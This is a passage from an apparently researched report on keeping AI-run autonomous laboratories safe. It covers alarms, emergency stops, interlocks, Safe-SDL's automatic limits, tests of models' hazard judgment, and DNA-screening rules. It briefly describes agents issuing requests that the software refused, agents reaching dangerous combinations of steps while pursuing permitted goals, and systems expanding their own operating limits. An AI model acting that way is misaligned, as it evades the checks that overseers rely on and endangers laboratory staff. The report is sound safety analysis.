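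These numbers come from large plants with central control rooms, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises smaller sites to adjust them. Both summaries give older figures and predate the fourth edition of EEMUA's guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024). A laboratory can treat the numbers as a rough guide to how much one person can handle.

By that guide, alarms from one AI agent could keep a person fully occupied. In the Toronto campaign, the software refused 12 of the agent's requests in the first 52 minutes. If each refusal had set off an alarm, the researcher would have received an average of 2.3 every ten minutes from a single instrument, and none would have needed a response, because the agent corrected itself. The international standard that ABB quotes reserves the word "alarm" for a condition that requires a timely response from the operator. A laboratory should therefore log such refusals and save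 its alarms for faults that a person has to deal with.

Reducing the number of alarms can help considerably. ABB describes a gas plant in Egypt where alarms fell from 400 every ten minutes to 8, and shutdowns fell from 25 a year to 6. ABB sells alarm-reduction services and picked this plant as a success, so other plants may gain less.

### Two faults at two in the morning

Suppose that a laboratory heats a mixture to 20°C, and that the mixture becomes dangerous at 65°C. At two in the morning the heater sticks on and warms the vessel by half a degree a minute. The process safety time is 90 minutes. An alarm at 30°C wakes a technician at home, who can control the equipment remotely. With some plausible invented times, the response looks like this:

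| Stage | Minutes |
|---|---|
| The temperature reaches the alarm setting | 20 |
| The technician wakes up and logs in | 10 |
| The technician finds that the heater has stuck on | 15 |
| The technician decides to cut the power, and does so | 5 |
| The vessel stops warming | 5 |
| Total | 55 |

The technician has 35 minutes to spare, but small changes would remove that margin. If the alarm were set at 50°C, it would sound after an hour and the total would be 95 minutes. The total would also be 95 minutes if the technician had to drive 40 minutes to the laboratory to reach the switch.

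Now suppose that the heat comes from the mixture itself. Many reactions go roughly twice as fast when the temperature rises by ten degrees. If the vessel starts warming at the same half a degree a minute and the rate doubles with every ten degrees, the first ten degrees take about 14 minutes, the next ten about 7, and the next less than 4. The mixture reaches 65°C in less than 28 minutes. The alarm sounds halfway through, leaving 13 minutes for a response that takes 35.

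The two faults would be hard to tell apart by temperature in the first few minutes. A technician who assumed the warming would continue at the same rate would expect to have plenty of time.

Some reactions are too fast for anyone to stop in time. The CSB measured a temperature rise of 1,300°C a minute in T2's second reaction. At that rate, the mixture would go from 20°C to 65°C in about two seconds. An expert beside the vessel with a hand on the switch might notice the first second of the rise. The laboratory would have to prevent such a reaction from starting or rely on automatic equipment, such as an interlock.

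### Why stopping can be dangerous

Switching off the heater works in the first case because the heater is the cause. At T2 the heating was already off, but the reaction was producing its own heat and would have continued to do so even if the operator had shut down all the equipment.

Shutting everything down could make matters worse. The CSB lists loss of cooling and stirrer failure among the common causes of runaway reactions, and an emergency stop that cut all the power would cause both by stopping the cooling pump and the stirrer.

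Engineers choose a safe state, a condition in which the equipment can stay without causing harm, and design the emergency stop to bring the process there. For a reaction that gives off heat, the heater and ingredient pumps might be off while the stirrer runs and the cooling is at full power. For a cabinet that holds toxic or infectious material, the fans that keep contaminated air inside should usually keep running. A robot arm holding an open container may need to put the container down and close it before stopping.

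Some processes cannot be brought to a safe state in time, and the remedy is to change the process. T2 loaded all the ingredients for the first reaction before heating them, so the operator had no supply to cut off. If a pump instead adds one ingredient slowly enough that the mixture uses it up as it arrives, stopping the pump leaves little to react. This makes an emergency stop button far more useful, although the reaction takes longer.

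An AI agent complicates this because stopping the agent is different from stopping the process. In Toronto, even the emergency stop couldn't interrupt an injection already under way. If an agent has been adjusting a reactor's cooling, stopping the agent may leave the reactor without enough cooling. The emergency stop has to hand control to a simpler system that will bring the process to its safe state without the agent.

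Oversight also depends on whether people are willing to stop the process. Operators at Milford Haven tried to keep the unit running, and a technician woken at night may hesitate to ruin a week-long experiment over an alarm that is probably false. If the safe state preserves most of the work, the technician has less reason to wait.

### Accidents in automated laboratories

There is little public evidence about how often automated laboratories have dangerous faults. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), a preprint that compares these laboratories with self-driving cars, warns of possible accidents ranging "from near-misses to catastrophic failures" but gives no basis for estimating their rate.

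Laboratories have described small faults in their own work, such as the foaming samples at Genentech and the blocked pipette tips in Google's test of VERID. They reported no injuries in either case, and neither fault put anyone under time pressure.

In both cases the agent noticed that something had gone wrong, but people had to work out the physical cause. Waiting for a person is harmless with dye and water, but in the self-heating example the technician had only 13 minutes to do everything.

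The chemical industry has documented its failures much better. The CSB counted 167 serious US accidents involving reactive chemicals between 1980 and mid-2001, which killed 108 people in total. More than half involved chemicals that the main federal safety rules didn't cover. According to UKOPA's guidance, British investigators recommended after Buncefield that companies also pool their data on incidents that could have been serious.

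Autonomous laboratories would benefit from a similar arrangement while they are still few and mostly handle harmless materials. T2's early overheated batches were near misses, and a chemist at another company might have recognized the danger. When a laboratory publishes only its successes, outsiders can't spot such warnings. The absence of reported accidents may mean that automated laboratories are safe, that few have worked with anything dangerous, or that nobody has collected the reports.

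### What people can cover, and what AI speed changes

Human monitoring is useful against faults that develop over tens of minutes or longer, show up on an instrument, and have a known remedy that the person on duty can apply. Examples include a stuck heater, a slow leak into a ventilated cabinet, and a failing freezer. Monitoring works badly against a reaction that runs away in seconds or a burst line that releases toxic gas beside a worker, and also against some slow harms. Laboratories usually have no instrument that detects a virus as it escapes, so the first sign may be a sick employee several days later. Staff can watch the air pressure and the fans instead, which would reveal a containment failure but not a contaminated glove.

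An AI system's speed doesn't move a hazard from one group to the other, but it does change how often people face such faults. Suppose that one experiment in 1,000 develops a dangerous fault, and that the person on duty stops nine out of ten, the most that HSE normally credits to an ordinary safety alarm:

| Experiments a week | Time between dangerous faults | Time between faults that nobody stops |
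|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 years | 19 years |
| 100 | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 1 week | 10 weeks |

A safeguard that might fail once in a chemist's career would fail five times a year in the busiest laboratory, with the same staff and chemistry. T2 took almost four years to reach its 175th batch, but a company with enough reactors to work 100 times as fast would do so in about two weeks.

The table may be too pessimistic about people. Someone who handles a real fault every week stays in practice and avoids the decline in attention that comes with waiting two years for one. AI could also shorten the early stages of the response. In the stuck-heater example, software that detected the unexpected warming after four minutes would give the technician 16 more minutes than the alarm did.

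The experiments an AI system chooses can change which hazards a laboratory faces. If researchers ask it to make more product per hour, it may choose hotter or more concentrated mixtures, which leave less time to intervene when something goes wrong. It may also keep working after a fault and could add more material to the vessel.

People make the same choices under commercial pressure, as T2 did when it enlarged its batches. A company that changes its process once can reassess the process safety time after that change, but an AI system that changes the mixture in every experiment may alter the safety time each time. The technician on call overnight would need to know the new figure beforehand.

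## Automatic limits that act without a person

When a fault causes harm faster than anyone can respond, staff can set a limit in advance, while they have time to think, and have a simple device enforce it in a fraction of a second. The device only has to compare a measurement with the limit, not follow the AI system's reasoning, so the system's speed matters much less. The harder problems are choosing the right limit and measuring the right thing.

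### Interlocks and safety instrumented systems

The most familiar automatic limit is an interlock, such as the switch that keeps a microwave oven from running with its door open. Laboratory centrifuges have a similar switch on the lid. An interlock works the same way whether a command comes from an AI agent or a technician.

Chemical plants also use safety instrumented systems, which carry out one or more safety functions. A glossary from PR electronics, an equipment maker, divides a typical safety function into a sensor, a logic solver and a final element. In a heated reactor, the sensor might be a thermometer, the logic solver a small controller that compares the reading with a limit of 80°C, and the final element a switch that cuts power to the heater.

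Engineers usually keep the safety system separate from the ordinary controls, which Pepperl+Fuchs' *Functional Safety in the Process Industry* calls the basic process control system. The ordinary controls run the process, and they are what an AI agent would command. If one thermometer serves both systems and sticks at 60°C, the vessel seems too cool, so the ordinary controls keep heating it and the safety system doesn't cut the power. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several protections, and a second thermometer could prevent it.

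Separation also protects the limit from the agent. If the agent can't write to the safety controller, it can't raise the 80°C limit, whether by mistake or on purpose.

Some devices need no electronics. A relief valve opens when the pressure inside a vessel gets too high, even if every computer in the building has failed. But someone has to work out the right setting beforehand. T2's reactor had an emergency vent, but it opened too late to prevent the explosion.

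### How reliable the equipment has to be

The process industry's standard for these systems is IEC 61511. It grades each safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL), and ANSI/ISA's *Functional Safety* (2018), the American edition of the standard's third part, gives guidance on choosing the level that a process needs. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* lists the usual figures:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
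|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The British regulator normally lets a company claim that an ordinary alarm with a human response reduces risk by at most a factor of ten. Even the lowest safety integrity level for an automatic system starts at that figure.

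The safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole function. If the sensor, the controller and the switch each fail one time in 200, each would fall within SIL 2 by itself. But the function fails if any of them does, which happens about 1.5% of the time, so together they reach only SIL 1.

These figures apply to functions that a process needs less than once a year, which PR electronics calls low demand. A busy autonomous laboratory could easily exceed that. If one experiment in 1,000 develops a dangerous fault, a laboratory that runs 1,000 experiments a week needs its safety function every week. For such frequent demand, engineers use a separate scale that counts dangerous failures per hour. At worst, a SIL 1 function on this scale fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. With a fault every week, an accident would soon follow such a failure, so the laboratory could expect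 one roughly every 11 years. By comparison, a person who stopped nine faults in ten would let one through every ten weeks.

The comparison heavily favours the machine, but it holds only if the sensor measures the right quantity and the limit is correct. A highly reliable switch set to 80°C offers no protection if the mixture explodes at 70°C.

### Safe-SDL's operating envelope

A chemical plant makes the same product for years, while an autonomous laboratory may change its mixture several times a day. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework that researchers at the Shanghai Innovation Institute and several other Chinese institutions published in February, attempts to adapt automatic limits to such frequent changes. It focuses mainly on the risk that an AI system writes a command that is correct as computer code but dangerous when a machine carries it out.

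People first define the operating envelope, the range of conditions within which the system may run. Safe-SDL describes the laboratory at any moment by a list of numbers, *x*, which includes temperatures, pressures, the positions of robots and the amounts of each material. Each limit is a function of these numbers that must not rise above zero:

cᵢ(x) ≤ 0

For a limit of 80°C, the function is the temperature minus 80. At 70°C it equals −10, which is allowed, and at 85°C it equals 5, which is not. Other functions can represent chemicals that must stay apart, areas a robot arm must not enter, or steps that must happen in order. The laboratory is inside its envelope only when it satisfies every limit.

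### Slowing down before the limit

A simple cut-out acts only when the process reaches the limit. If the limit were 80°C, an AI system could heat a vessel at 3°C a minute until the cut-out turned off the power, and the hot jacket would then keep heating the vessel past the limit. Safe-SDL therefore adds a control barrier function, a method from control theory that slows the process as it approaches the limit.

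The method starts with the remaining safety margin, *h*. In this example:

h = 80 − temperature

The margin may shrink, but only at a rate in proportion to what is left of it:

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

The factor γ (gamma) determines how cautious the rule is. With a factor of 0.1 per minute, the rule becomes:

heating rate ≤ 0.1 × (80 − temperature)

At 70°C the vessel may warm by at most 1°C a minute, and at 78°C by at most 0.2°C. If it always warmed as fast as the rule allowed, the margin below 80°C would halve about every seven minutes, and the temperature would approach that limit without reaching it.

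Software checks each command against the rule before it reaches the heater, and replaces a forbidden command with the nearest one the rule allows. If the AI system requests 3°C a minute at 70°C, the heater warms at 1°C a minute. A request for 0.5°C a minute goes through unchanged. *Safe-SDL* presents this as a way to preserve as much of the AI's experiment as safety permits.

### When the cooling is too weak

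Now suppose that the mixture also heats itself by 1.5°C a minute, and that the cooling can remove only 1°C a minute. Even with the heater off and the cooling at full power, the vessel warms by half a degree a minute:

| Temperature | Fastest warming the rule allows, per minute | Slowest warming the equipment can achieve, per minute | Can the equipment obey the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60°C | 2.0°C | 0.5°C | Yes |
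| 70°C | 1.0°C | 0.5°C | Yes |
| 75°C | 0.5°C | 0.5°C | Only just |
| 78°C | 0.2°C | 0.5°C | No |

Above 75°C, no available command satisfies the rule. Even if the software keeps the cooling at full power, the mixture reaches 80°C ten minutes later.

A different factor wouldn't help. With 0.5 per minute instead of 0.1, the equipment could comply with the rule up to 79°C, but the vessel would still reach 80°C, and the software would detect the problem only two minutes before it did.

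A control barrier function guarantees safety only if the equipment can satisfy the rule at every point inside the envelope. Here it can't, so the guarantee never applied, even at 60°C, where the rule was easy to satisfy. A chemist can find this out before the experiment by comparing the maximum cooling rate with the fastest self-heating that could occur below the limit. If the cooling could remove 2°C a minute, the equipment could satisfy the rule up to 80°C. With weaker cooling, the chemist has to change the process, for instance by using a smaller batch or adding one ingredient slowly.

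To make this comparison, the chemist needs to know how fast the mixture heats itself, including near the limit, where it usually reacts faster. For a familiar reaction, somebody has probably measured that rate. For a new one, the laboratory would need to start with amounts so small that even a bad guess about the rate would be harmless.

### Checking a command before it runs

The guarantee also assumes that software measures and corrects the process continuously, but many laboratory commands run for a while before anything checks the result. If software let a vessel at 70°C heat by 1°C a minute and didn't check again for 15 minutes, the vessel would reach 85°C.

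Safe-SDL therefore puts each command through a fixed sequence:

1. The AI system requests a change, and software records the request and the reasoning behind it.
2. Software reserves the equipment, so that no other agent can use it, and takes readings from the sensors.
3. A simulation predicts what will happen between the current state and the requested one.
4. Software tests the whole prediction against the limits.
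5. If the prediction passes, the machines carry out the command. They stop if the sensors show that the process has departed too far from the prediction.
6. Software confirms that the result matches the request, and releases the equipment.

In an example from Safe-SDL, an AI system wants to add a catalyst all at once to finish a reaction quickly. The simulation predicts that the temperature would jump to 300°C, so the software rejects the command and prompts the AI system to add the catalyst more slowly. The AI system then proposes adding it drop by drop over half an hour, and the software accepts. Checking the ingredient list alone would not have told the two versions apart, because both use the same ingredients.

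For the simulation, Safe-SDL recommends quick, simple models for routine steps and detailed ones for new materials or reactions that might run away. It also acknowledges that a new reaction may need cautious assumptions until someone has measured how much heat it releases. The system would therefore have the least freedom in the experiments for which researchers most want to use it.

Even this is too slow for the fastest processes, so the physical design has to limit the damage. One heating technique, for example, takes materials above 3,000 kelvin (about 2,700°C) within milliseconds. A laboratory can restrict the total energy available to such equipment so that the vessel can withstand the worst possible release.

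### What testing Safe-SDL has had

Other engineers could build on the Safe-SDL framework, but the paper offers little evidence for it. The team presents the catalyst case as a real intervention but doesn't name the reaction or give any measurements. They call the paper version 1.0 and promise results from working laboratories in later versions.

The paper also relies on tests in which AI models made poor safety judgments. Those tests are a good reason to want automatic limits, but they don't show that Safe-SDL's limits would stop the resulting mistakes. A better test would send many dangerous and harmless commands through the whole system and count how many dangerous ones it allowed and how many harmless ones it blocked.

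Delley and colleagues drew on Safe-SDL for the limits in Google's VERID simulation, such as maximum stirring speeds, but their experiments with dye and water didn't test the rules about incompatible chemicals.

Engineers can prove mathematically that some safety software obeys its rules. Safe-SDL cites Safe-ROS, a robot design in which a program checks that requirements, such as stopping within a set time when an obstacle comes too close, hold for every sequence of inputs that its model of the robot allows. This is stronger than ordinary testing, but the model may leave out something about the real machine. According to Safe-SDL, the verified part is also usually a small fraction of the software. Sensor drivers and communications often get only conventional tests, although a mistake in either could give the verified part a false temperature reading.

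### Whether AI models can judge hazards

People have to write the limits, and they may not know every hazard. An AI model that could read a plan and point out the dangers would help.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *LabSafety Bench*, tested this ability in 19 AI models. They wrote 765 multiple-choice questions in line with US workplace-safety rules, 133 of which include a picture. They also described 404 realistic laboratory situations and used them for 3,128 open-ended tasks, in which a model has to identify hazards or predict the consequences of an action. The best scores were:

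| Test | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, text only | GPT-4o | 86.55% |
| Multiple choice with a picture | GPT-4o | 84.96% |
| Predicting consequences | DeepSeek-R1 | 85.85% |
| Identifying hazards | GPT-4o-mini | 67.85% |

The models did much better when they could choose from a list than when they had to think of the hazards themselves, as reviewing a new plan requires. On the hazard test, they averaged 70% on the most common hazards but only 53% on improper ways of carrying out the work, a category that an agent running a laboratory would need to handle well.

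GPT-4o-mini's top score partly reflects how much it wrote, since a longer list of hazards is more likely to include the right ones. When Zhou and colleagues made every model list the same number of hazards, the larger GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4o-mini. They also found that models concentrated on hazards that seemed dramatic and neglected others. When asked which pair of chemicals becomes more toxic in combination, GPT-4o picked two that both damage the liver, but whose effects only add up. Letting models look up reference material often made their answers worse.

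These scores cover models released no later than early 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a test published in March that also covers planning and visual perception, still found significant weaknesses in how models interpret complex laboratory risks, partly because they had trouble recognizing transparent equipment, which is common in laboratories. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), an August review, adds that language models struggle with long plans, so they may not foresee the later effects of an early step.

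AI models can also monitor a laboratory through cameras. Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built Chemist Eye, which uses ordinary, depth and infrared cameras to detect fires, missing protective equipment and people in medical trouble, and can steer robots away from danger. The team reported that, in a laboratory with three mobile robots, it detected about 97% of hazards and made the right decision about 95% of the time. But *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) notes that most such systems look for only one kind of problem, and an ordinary camera would not show a colourless gas.

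El Agente Seguro, an AI agent for chemical safety, addresses the chemistry more directly. Kang, Leong and colleagues described it in a June 2026 preprint, and several of its developers also worked on the Toronto campaign. Liu and colleagues suggested adding it to the approval step but didn't use it in their campaign, so their results don't show how many hazards it would find or how often it would raise false alarms.

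An AI model's weaknesses matter less if it can only tighten the limits. If the model flags a hazard that the chemist forgot, the chemist can lower the maximum temperature. If it misses one, the laboratory is no worse off than it would be without the model, provided the chemist doesn't check less carefully because the model is there. Letting the model approve experiments or relax limits would be much riskier, because one missed hazard could then cause an accident.

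### When the sensor is wrong

An automatic limit acts on the sensor's reading, which may differ from the real temperature. If the thermometer in the 80°C example reads 5°C too low, the software receives a reading of 75°C when the vessel is really at 80°C, and it allows the temperature to keep rising by half a degree a minute. The vessel then approaches 85°C, while the recorded temperatures stay within the limit.

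*Safe-SDL* recommends requiring different kinds of sensor to agree before a dangerous step begins. Two identical thermometers in the same cool corner of a vessel may agree on a reading that is too low, but a pressure gauge might show that the mixture is hotter.

A sensor can also work perfectly and still not detect that a reaction has gone wrong. The team recounts a case in which an AI-directed synthesis made an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the intended product. The instrument identified substances by mass, so the system treated the step as successful and continued. The result was a complex mixture, and the remedy was to add an instrument that works on a different principle. Nobody was in danger, but another by-product might have been unstable or toxic.

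Safe-SDL reports that incidents in autonomous laboratories have included overheating, robot collisions, mix-ups of materials and lapses in biological containment. It attributes them mostly to poorly specified limits, missing sensors or too little checking of the AI's procedures. It gives no dates, places or numbers for these incidents, so the list is little help in judging how common they are.

### Hazards that nobody wrote down

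A common precaution against dangerous mixtures is a table of which chemicals must not be mixed. For a laboratory with 50 materials, the table has to cover 1,225 pairs, which is manageable because chemists already know most of the dangerous ones. But there are 19,600 possible groups of three, and a table of pairs doesn't show whether a third material makes a safe pair dangerous. The danger may also depend on temperature or on the order in which the robot adds the materials. And a reaction may create a substance that isn't in the table.

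A laboratory can reduce this problem by listing what it allows instead of what it forbids. If the robots may use only combinations that a chemist has approved, the software blocks unfamiliar ones by default. The Safe-SDL paper argues that a list of permitted materials would also block a harmful request, even if someone had tricked the AI model into cooperating. The drawback is that the list limits exploration, which may be what the laboratory bought the AI system to do.

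### Limits that people widen

When a limit often stops harmless experiments, people may switch it off or widen it, as the Toronto researcher did with the injection limit. Their objections are sometimes reasonable, because a badly chosen limit wastes work without making anyone safer. Safe-SDL proposes recording how often the software blocks safe operations, so that a laboratory can use the record to correct such limits. It would also make safety engineers and compliance officers responsible for the limits and leave the research goals to the scientists. A scientist who wanted a wider limit to collect more data would then have to persuade someone with less to gain from the data.

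A good record can also lead people to widen limits too soon. Safe-SDL suggests giving a system more autonomy after it has run long enough without incident, typically for hundreds of operations. But a system that caused an incident in one of every 100 operations would have about a 5% chance of completing 300 without one. In a laboratory that runs 1,000 experiments a week, that system would cause about ten incidents weekly. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the laboratory would need about 3,000 incident-free operations.

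A fast laboratory can collect 3,000 results in three weeks, so speed helps safety here. But those results apply only to conditions the laboratory has already tried, and people usually widen a limit to try new ones. The same problem affects a longer-term idea in the Safe-SDL paper, letting the system expand its own envelope as it gains experience. The Safe-SDL paper says this would need separate checks to confirm that the risk hadn't increased.

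### Harm that no sensor detects in time

Automatic limits work best for quantities such as temperature, pressure and position, which instruments can measure almost instantly. Infection and poisoning are harder to limit this way because the harm happens inside the body, and by the time symptoms appear, a machine can no longer prevent the exposure.

*Safe-SDL* suggests that biological laboratories use particle counters, microbial sampling and alerts that suspend work when contamination gets too high. A particle counter responds quickly, but it can't tell a virus from dust. Sampling can identify an organism, but someone has to collect and analyse the sample, which may take hours or days. The paper gives no response times for either, so it is unclear whether its alerts would come soon enough to protect anyone.

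Toxic gases are easier to detect when the laboratory knows which gas to expect, because it can buy detectors for many common ones. An AI system that invents new molecules may produce one for which no detector exists and whose toxicity nobody has measured. Safe-SDL's rules can't refer to that toxicity because it isn't among the numbers in *x*.

A laboratory has to set automatic limits on something it can measure, such as the air pressure inside a containment cabinet. An interlock can stop work when that pressure rises too close to the room's, since contaminated air might then leak out.

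Limiting the amount of material protects people without relying on sensors. If the whole supply of a toxic compound is too small to injure anyone, it doesn't matter how quickly the laboratory detects a leak. For a new compound, somebody still has to estimate what amount would be harmless. This protection is much weaker for an infectious organism, because a tiny amount can multiply after it escapes. People therefore have to decide before the work begins which organisms the machines may handle.

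## Work spread across several fields and organisations

The decision about what the machines may handle is often divided among people in different organizations. A biosafety committee approves the research, a purchasing office buys the supplies, another company makes the DNA, and a remote laboratory may run the experiment. An AI agent can deal with all of them while doing the chemistry, the biology and the programming. The sceptics' premise about breadth is stronger here than in a single laboratory, because even a reviewer who knew every field would see only one part of the work.

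### A project made of harmless steps

Suppose a project has four steps, each reviewed by a different organization. Each step is routine and has many ordinary uses, and the project is dangerous only when all four are combined. Each reviewer does their job, correctly finding that the step has a legitimate use and approving it, but nobody assesses the project as a whole.

This example uses invented numbers to show how much information a reviewer loses by seeing only one step. Suppose 100,000 harmless projects are under way at once, each step appears in 5% of them, and the steps occur independently of one another.

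| Steps the reviewer can see | Harmless projects that look the same |
|---|---|
| One | 5,000 |
| Two | 250 |
| Three | 12 or 13 |
| All four | Fewer than 1 |

A reviewer who sees only step A has 5,000 harmless projects to rule out. Seeing all four steps would leave almost none if the steps were unrelated, but in practice they tend to occur together. If 200 harmless projects in some branch of medicine need all four, the reviewer still has to tell the dangerous project from those 200, and needs to understand that branch of medicine to do it.

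Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* applies the same reasoning to AI agents. An agent may retrieve a paper, summarize data, write a script and suggest an experiment, and the result may be unsafe even though each step is unobjectionable. The article concludes that people should oversee "the evolving plan" instead of single responses. It adds that an agent can reach a dangerous combination while pursuing a permitted goal, even if nobody asks for harm.

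Organisations divided work across fields and among themselves long before AI. But a project that crossed four fields used to need specialists from each, and any of them might have asked an awkward question or refused to help. If one AI agent replaces them, the project loses the people who understood a part of it and knew what it was for. The agent might also refuse, but a single AI model's judgment then has to cover all four fields.

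### Who sees what

| Reviewer | What it usually sees | What it usually doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Biosafety committee | The research proposal and the containment plan | Changes made after approval |
| Purchasing office | The item, the price and the supplier | The experiment |
| DNA synthesis company | The DNA sequence and the customer | What the customer does with the DNA |
| Remote laboratory | The client, the procedure and the results of its own runs | Work done elsewhere |
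| AI developer | The agent's messages and commands, if they pass through its service | What physically happened |

At the start, the biosafety committee sees more of the project than anyone else. Institutions can assess risky research before it begins, according to Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*. They can ask how the laboratory will contain the material, who will have access to it, and whether the benefits justify the risks. But the committee reviews a written proposal, and an agent like AutoDNA can change its procedure afterwards. The committee may never learn of the change unless it triggers a hold point.

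Biosafety staff in the US also have more to do. The government published a policy on high-risk life sciences research in July 2026. The director of the National Institutes of Health says it will hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting such research (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). New rules on synthetic DNA followed four months later. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects them to create a huge amount of work for biosafety officers (王, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 2026, a Chinese summary of an article in *Science*).

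An AI developer may see more of the plan than anyone else but, as Anthropic found, it can't always tell real laboratory work from a simulation. A developer that releases a model openly may see nothing, because customers can run the model on their own computers, so it has to take precautions before release. Evo 2, for example, is an openly released model of genetic code, and Gavi notes that its developers left viruses that infect people out of its training data.

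### What a DNA company checks

Many laboratories order DNA from companies that build it to a sequence the customer supplies. In a security check called screening, the company compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fills, delays or rejects the order, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains.

The customer check covers both the person and the institution. Guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says the person should belong to a legitimate institution, have a legitimate need for the DNA, and raise no warning signs. The institution should have legal standing and a reason to use such material.

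*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, argues that DNA orders are the best place to intervene. IFP and its research partners assessed more than 200 alternatives, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising. A DNA sequence can show whether the customer wants a piece of smallpox or a gene for a fluorescent protein, so the company selling it can often recognize the danger without knowing anything else about the project. An order for pipettes gives almost no indication of how they will be used.

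Not every company screens. Companies tend to think the risk is small because, as far as IFP knows, no one has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. They also pay for the screening, while the public gets most of the benefit.

### What the rules require in late 2026

No binding global standard requires all suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids to carry out the same checks. The scrutiny an order receives can therefore depend less on its risk than on the supplier and the country, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*. The international technical standard ISO 20688-2 has included screening requirements since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that it doesn't oblige any country to adopt them.

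| | Status in November 2026 | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| US | Mandatory for federally funded research, in stages until October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| EU | No uniform mandatory system, though a proposed law includes screening | Depends on the country |
| UK | Voluntary guidance, with a law under consideration | Nobody yet |

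Under the US policy of 5 November 2026, researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, lists the requirements for certification. A supplier must screen orders with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check its customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. The benchtop machines must not run any job that verified software hasn't authorized. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years.

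The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories. NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and that a later administration could change the policy. According to 王, Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have enough money to do the work in time.

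Congress is considering two bills that could extend screening to the rest of the market, and The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes a similar bill in California. The industry mostly isn't resisting. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for a legal requirement. Leaders of American DNA companies also signed it, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a statement from the Foundation for American Innovation, which helped organize the letter.

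The EU is still choosing its approach to screening. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, conditions on EU research funding and procurement, and a mandatory law for all member countries. The US policy resembles the funding option. IFP reports that the EU's proposed Biotech Act includes screening as a central security measure, even though the Act mostly reduces regulation.

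The UK government describes its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* as voluntary. Under the guidance, suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and have customers update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. For some organisms, suppliers should also ask for proof that the customer may legally have the sequence. By August 2026, ministers were considering changing the law to require screening, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

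### How much of the market is covered

IFP counts roughly 200 companies worldwide that make DNA long enough to contain a gene. About 25% are in the US, 33% in China and 11% in the EU. The US looks more important by market share, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) puts at 55%.

A group of leading suppliers in the US, Europe, the UK and China has screened orders voluntarily for more than a decade, but IFP concludes that too few companies take part. In its model, raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% did little to reduce the risk, while the benefit grew quickly once the share passed 50% to 60%. IFP wants more than 80% of companies to screen by 2030.

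By that measure, the current rules fall well short. Even if the US and the EU required every supplier on their territory to screen, the laws would cover only about 36% of companies. Adding China would bring the figure to 69%. Voluntary screening elsewhere could make up the difference, and so could pressure from trade. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep access to American customers. IFP spoke to a German company that had started using a better screening tool for this reason.

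People disagree about whether screening is worth much when only some suppliers do it. ChinaTalk argues that one poorly regulated supplier can defeat the system for everyone. IFP replies that screening also deters people, because anyone who orders something dangerous risks an investigation. It compares screening to hidden tracking devices in cars, which sharply reduced thefts in American cities even though fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because in IFP's own model, screening by 10% or 20% of companies achieves almost nothing. The model itself depends on hard-to-test assumptions about how attackers behave.

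### Client checks at remote laboratories

A remote laboratory is well placed to notice danger because it knows both the client and the work. In the Ginkgo project, staff wrote the robots' instructions and bought every new reagent. A laboratory like that could ask a client the questions a DNA company asks and also read the procedure before running it.

None of the US, EU and UK measures described above was written for these client checks, and no separate rule appears to require them. A remote laboratory still has to follow the ordinary laws on dangerous pathogens, but otherwise it seems largely free to decide which clients to accept and how closely to check them. There seems to be no reliable figure for how many laboratories check their clients.

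Work on this is only beginning. In November 2026 the biosecurity nonprofit Sentinel Bio announced a program on automated laboratories and contract research organizations, which do research for clients. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) say the program will also cover physical materials such as live pathogens. They want to combine signs of misuse from different parts of the supply chain and find ways to pass them to the police.

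Cost should not prevent a laboratory from checking who its clients are. IFP cites a study in which a customer check cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. For a laboratory with 500 clients, the total would be about $7,000 with a human reviewer or $600 with AI assistance. Reading every client's procedures would cost far more, because it requires people who understand the procedures.

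### Materials that trigger a review by themselves

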